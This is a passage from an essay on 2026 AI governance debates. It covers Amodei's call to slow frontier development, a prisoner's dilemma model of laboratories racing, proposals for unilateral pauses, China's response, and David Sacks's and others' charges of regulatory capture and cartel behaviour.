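Amodei partly defends the market. He says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the same practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. Accelerationists say this kind of decentralized pressure will make AI safer. Amodei thinks the pressure is very strong, but he concludes that universal compliance requires a law.

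The difficulty resembles a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for two laboratories, with the first laboratory's score listed first.

| | Second slows | Second races |
|---|---|---|
| First slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each laboratory scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced. Anthropic has made a similar argument. In a statement quoted second-hand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), it said that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

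The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks people give up too easily on the idea of a single laboratory pausing alone. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a laboratory stop work on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume capabilities work if nobody follows.

Suppose the laboratories in the table face the same choice every month for a year. One laboratory slows down alone for the first month and loses 1 point. If its rival then joins for the other 11 months, the first laboratory gains 22 points. Slowing down first is worthwhile if the chance that the rival joins is better than 1 in 22. The rival has a good reason to join, since the first laboratory will otherwise go back to racing.

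The real odds could be much worse, because there are more than two competitors and each would have to know whether the others had stopped. Irving points out that companies rarely act on such ambiguous evidence. Evaluators inside each laboratory would make the evidence clearer, which is the main purpose Amodei gives for them.

China makes the problem harder. It called the proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate, and to resume it, slowly, only if China is determined to race.

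Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

The evidence from 2026 suggests that companies can regulate themselves for a few weeks after an incident of their own. No company tried a long pause alone, so it is still possible that others would have followed if one had.

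### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

The most prominent critic of these proposals was David Sacks, who advises President Trump on science and technology and was the White House's AI and cryptocurrency czar until March 2026. In September he told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. He wrote that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused them of wanting an antitrust exemption so that they could form a cartel. He also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

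The suspicion of a cartel is reasonable. Antitrust law exists because competitors who agree to produce less can usually charge more, and an agreement to release fewer models could have that effect whatever its purpose. But the same law might stop companies from making the agreement Sacks recommends. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

In November, Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that the requirements impose fixed costs that a big laboratory selling one family of models can absorb, but that businesses building many small custom models could not. Andreessen's firm, a16z, makes the same charge against advocates of AI regulation in general, and repeats Andreessen's comparison of them to Baptists and bootleggers.

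How far Sacks is right depends on which models the law would cover. A business that adapts a small model to answer customers' questions could struggle to pay for an audit, so requiring one would favor Anthropic. The proposed wait before companies could use a new model to help build the next one would hardly affect that business, but it would restrict the few leading AI companies, including Anthropic. Exempting small models would answer most of Sacks's objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that people can download and alter.

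Other critics doubted the companies' motives without sharing Sacks's politics. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, and concluded that companies should not set the pace. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepted that the calls might be sincere, but thought a slower pace would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. These are good reasons for someone other than the companies to write the rules, but they are not evidence that the danger is imaginary.

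The government has shown that it can act quickly. In June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, according to Parekh. But after Amodei's first essay, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to respond. On September 29 the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. By the start of December Congress had passed no new law.

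Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of official approval. This puts him at odds with Anjney Midha of a16z, who argued in 2024 that model developers should have no liability. He is closer to Buterin, who in January 2025 also started with liability but wanted a stronger measure in reserve in case it was not enough. From December 9, European rules will extend liability by treating standalone software as a product, so a company can owe compensation for a defect even if it wasn't careless.
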